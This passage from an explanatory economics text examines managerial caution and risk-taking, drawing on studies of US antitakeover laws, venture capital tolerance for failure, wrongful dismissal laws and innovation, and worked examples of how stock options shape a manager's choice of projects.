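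Lovallo, Koller, Uhlaner and Kahneman made the portfolio argument in a 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article. As McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman* summarizes it, an individual project's risk matters less than what it adds to the company's overall risk.

The argument depends on the projects being largely independent. If the results have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because all the projects would suffer in a recession, the standard deviation of the total profit rises from 8.8 to 19.2. If the projects all succeed or fail together, the company has a 60% chance of losing everything it invested. Caution may also be right for a single project large enough to bankrupt the company.

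The company could judge the managers on their combined results, which would give each of them only a 5% chance of being part of a loss. But each would then bear only a twentieth of the cost of their own idleness, so the company would have less protection against managers who don't try.

### Managers protected from takeover

Records of real decisions avoid the problem of hypothetical answers. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against the wishes of its managers, who usually lose their jobs. Between 1985 and 1997, 33 US states adopted business combination laws, which made such takeovers harder. A buyer with a large stake had to wait three to five years before merging with the company, unless the board had approved the deal in advance.

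In *Playing it safe?*, Gormley and Matsa (2016) used these laws to study what managers do when their jobs become safer. Each law covers companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever they operate, so the researchers could compare protected and unprotected companies operating in the same state and industry. The estimates below come from the 2014 version of the study.

| Outcome | Change after the law |
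|---|---|
| Volatility of the share price | −5% |
| Cash holdings | +13% |
| Acquisitions of other companies | +27% |
| Acquisitions outside the company's own industry | +25% |

The protected managers took less risk, although they should have taken more if fear of dismissal were the main cause of caution. The takeover threat had probably discouraged excessive caution, because a company that passes up good projects has a low share price, which attracts buyers. The laws weakened this pressure but did not protect managers from the consequences of a failing business.

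The acquisitions help show that managers wanted less risk and not just less work, since buying another company takes a lot of effort. Protected managers tended to choose large, growing companies with plenty of cash. Companies' share prices fell by an average of 1.2% when they announced these deals, which suggests that the deals hurt shareholders. The fall is not conclusive, because companies paid for most of the deals with shares, and investors may treat a share issue as bad news in itself.

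Managers who had more to lose reacted more strongly. Companies with above-median debt, which are closer to bankruptcy, made 30% more acquisitions outside their industry, while those with less debt did not increase their acquisitions. The increase was also greatest under chief executives younger than 55, who have more of their careers ahead of them. Managers who made more acquisitions after the laws were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

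The main objection to this interpretation is that the laws may have made little difference to managers. A board can also defend itself with a poison pill, a plan that dilutes a hostile buyer's stake by letting all other shareholders acquire new shares. It can adopt one within a day, and courts in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, upheld such plans in 1985. Many legal scholars therefore argue that managers already had all the protection they needed.

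Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, found that the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially once they accounted for other laws, court rulings and companies' existing defences. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, used newer methods for laws that take effect at different times and found little evidence of any consistent effect on companies.

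Baker tested seven outcomes, including profitability, debt and cash, but not share-price volatility or acquisitions. The cash results don't fit well with Gormley and Matsa's work. In the data Baker reanalysed, companies covered by a law initially appeared to hold slightly less cash relative to their assets, not more, and the difference was no longer significant after controlling for other laws.

Gormley and Matsa had anticipated some of the objections. Their results held when they controlled for other takeover laws and court rulings, and when they left out companies incorporated in Delaware, which supplied half their observations. Acquisitions also rose only after the laws passed. But Karpoff and Wittry counted 81 papers that had used such laws to study companies. Even if the laws had no effect, about four in 81 independent tests would be significant at the usual 5% level. The finding on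 acquisitions therefore needs a new test with Baker's methods.

Other research on the same laws suggests that protection leads to idleness. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker, 2023) describes an influential 2003 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected managers raised wages and closed fewer old factories, while productivity and profits fell. They called this a preference for the quiet life. Both reactions could occur in different companies. Gormley and Matsa found that profitability tended to fall after the laws in companies that had little debt or whose managers owned few shares. Managers in those companies had less reason to fear bankruptcy and less reason to work hard. These findings are open to the same doubt about whether the laws mattered.

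### Investors who tolerate failure

A new company depends on investors who can stop funding it after a disappointing year. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, measured venture capital firms' tolerance for failure by how willing they were to keep investing in ventures that were doing badly. Among the companies they backed that later went public, those with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, and investors' tolerance mattered most for ventures with a high risk of failure.

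Tolerant investors may choose more inventive companies. Tian and Wang tested for this and concluded that it did not explain their results. But their sample contains only companies that went public. If a tolerant investor backs ten bold ventures and only one goes public, the other nine are missing from the data, so the study can't show whether tolerance produced more innovation per dollar invested. Longer funding also pays for more research, which could lead to more inventions even if the founders never worried about failure.

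Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf object on theoretical grounds that investors who promise to tolerate failure may choose less radical projects. Suppose that a conventional project and a radical one would each bring an average profit of 1 without the promise, and that continuing after a failed first test loses the investor 2 on average. If the conventional project fails its first test 20% of the time, the promise costs 0.4 and reduces the average profit to 0.6. If the radical project fails 90% of the time, the promise costs 1.8 and turns the profit into a loss of 0.8. An investor who is free to stop can fund both. Tolerance can thus encourage founders to experiment while making the most experimental projects harder to fund.

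### Laws against unfair dismissal

Laws that make employees harder to fire might encourage them to try risky ideas. In *Labor Laws and Innovation* (2010), Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian argue that strict labour laws in effect commit companies not to punish short-run failures. They compared patents and citations across countries as their labour laws changed, and concluded that stricter laws encourage innovation.

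*Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (2012) offers a different explanation for a similar pattern within the United States. US employers have traditionally been able to fire people at will, but between 1970 and 1999 courts in 13 states adopted a good-faith exception, which forbids firing someone in bad faith, such as to avoid paying a promised reward. After a state adopted the exception, companies' annual patents rose by 12.2% and citations to their patents by 18.8%, compared with companies in other states. The effect appeared after two years and only in industries that rely heavily on innovation.

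In this explanation, the law protects people who succeed. The paper describes a lawsuit by two video-game developers who said the publisher Activision had fired them weeks before it owed them royalties on a very successful game. Activision denied this and accused them of misconduct.

The running example shows how such protection could encourage risk without changing the reward for failure. Suppose a success is worth 2 to an employee, but the employer withholds the reward half of the time. A success is then worth 1 on average, so the risky action is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 to the employee, less than the safe action's 0.40. A law that guarantees the reward raises the risky action's value to 0.60, although a failure still earns nothing. An increase in patents after a dismissal law is therefore not enough to show that people had been afraid of failing.

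Companies might also have invented more because the law made workers more expensive to employ, giving them a reason to develop labour-saving technology. Acharya and colleagues considered this unlikely because research spending did not rise. The results also held without California and Massachusetts, which had strong protections and produced about a fifth of US patents. But that leaves only 11 adopting states, two of which later repealed the exception, so other changes in a few states could have affected the estimate. The laws also took effect at different times, and Baker found that standard methods can mislead in that situation. Patents record successful inventions, so a rise in their number doesn't show that employees attempted riskier projects.

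### Shares and options

Companies often pay managers in shares or share options to make them care about the share price. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises above that level and can't be worth less than zero. This limit on losses can encourage risk-taking, as other forms of limited liability do, but a large holding can also make a risk-averse manager more cautious.

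Suppose a company's share will be worth 10 without a new project. With the project, it will be worth 5 or 16 with equal probability, an average of 10.5. The manager's only pay is one option, and the manager's utility is the square root of the option's value. If the option lets the manager buy the share at 10, it is worth nothing without the project and has a 50% chance of being worth 6 with it, so the manager accepts the project.

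An option to buy the share at 2 is already worth 8. The project would change that to 3 or 14, which lowers the manager's average utility from 2.83 to 2.74, so the manager refuses the project even though it would benefit shareholders. A manager who holds an ordinary share would also refuse. This fits Gormley and Matsa's finding that acquisitions outside the company's industry increased only where managers owned an above-median stake in the company.

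Setting the purchase price at 10 also creates a danger that the manager will accept a project that lowers the average share price. For example, the manager would accept a project that left the share worth either 1 or 14, an average of 7.5, because the option would be worth either nothing or 4.
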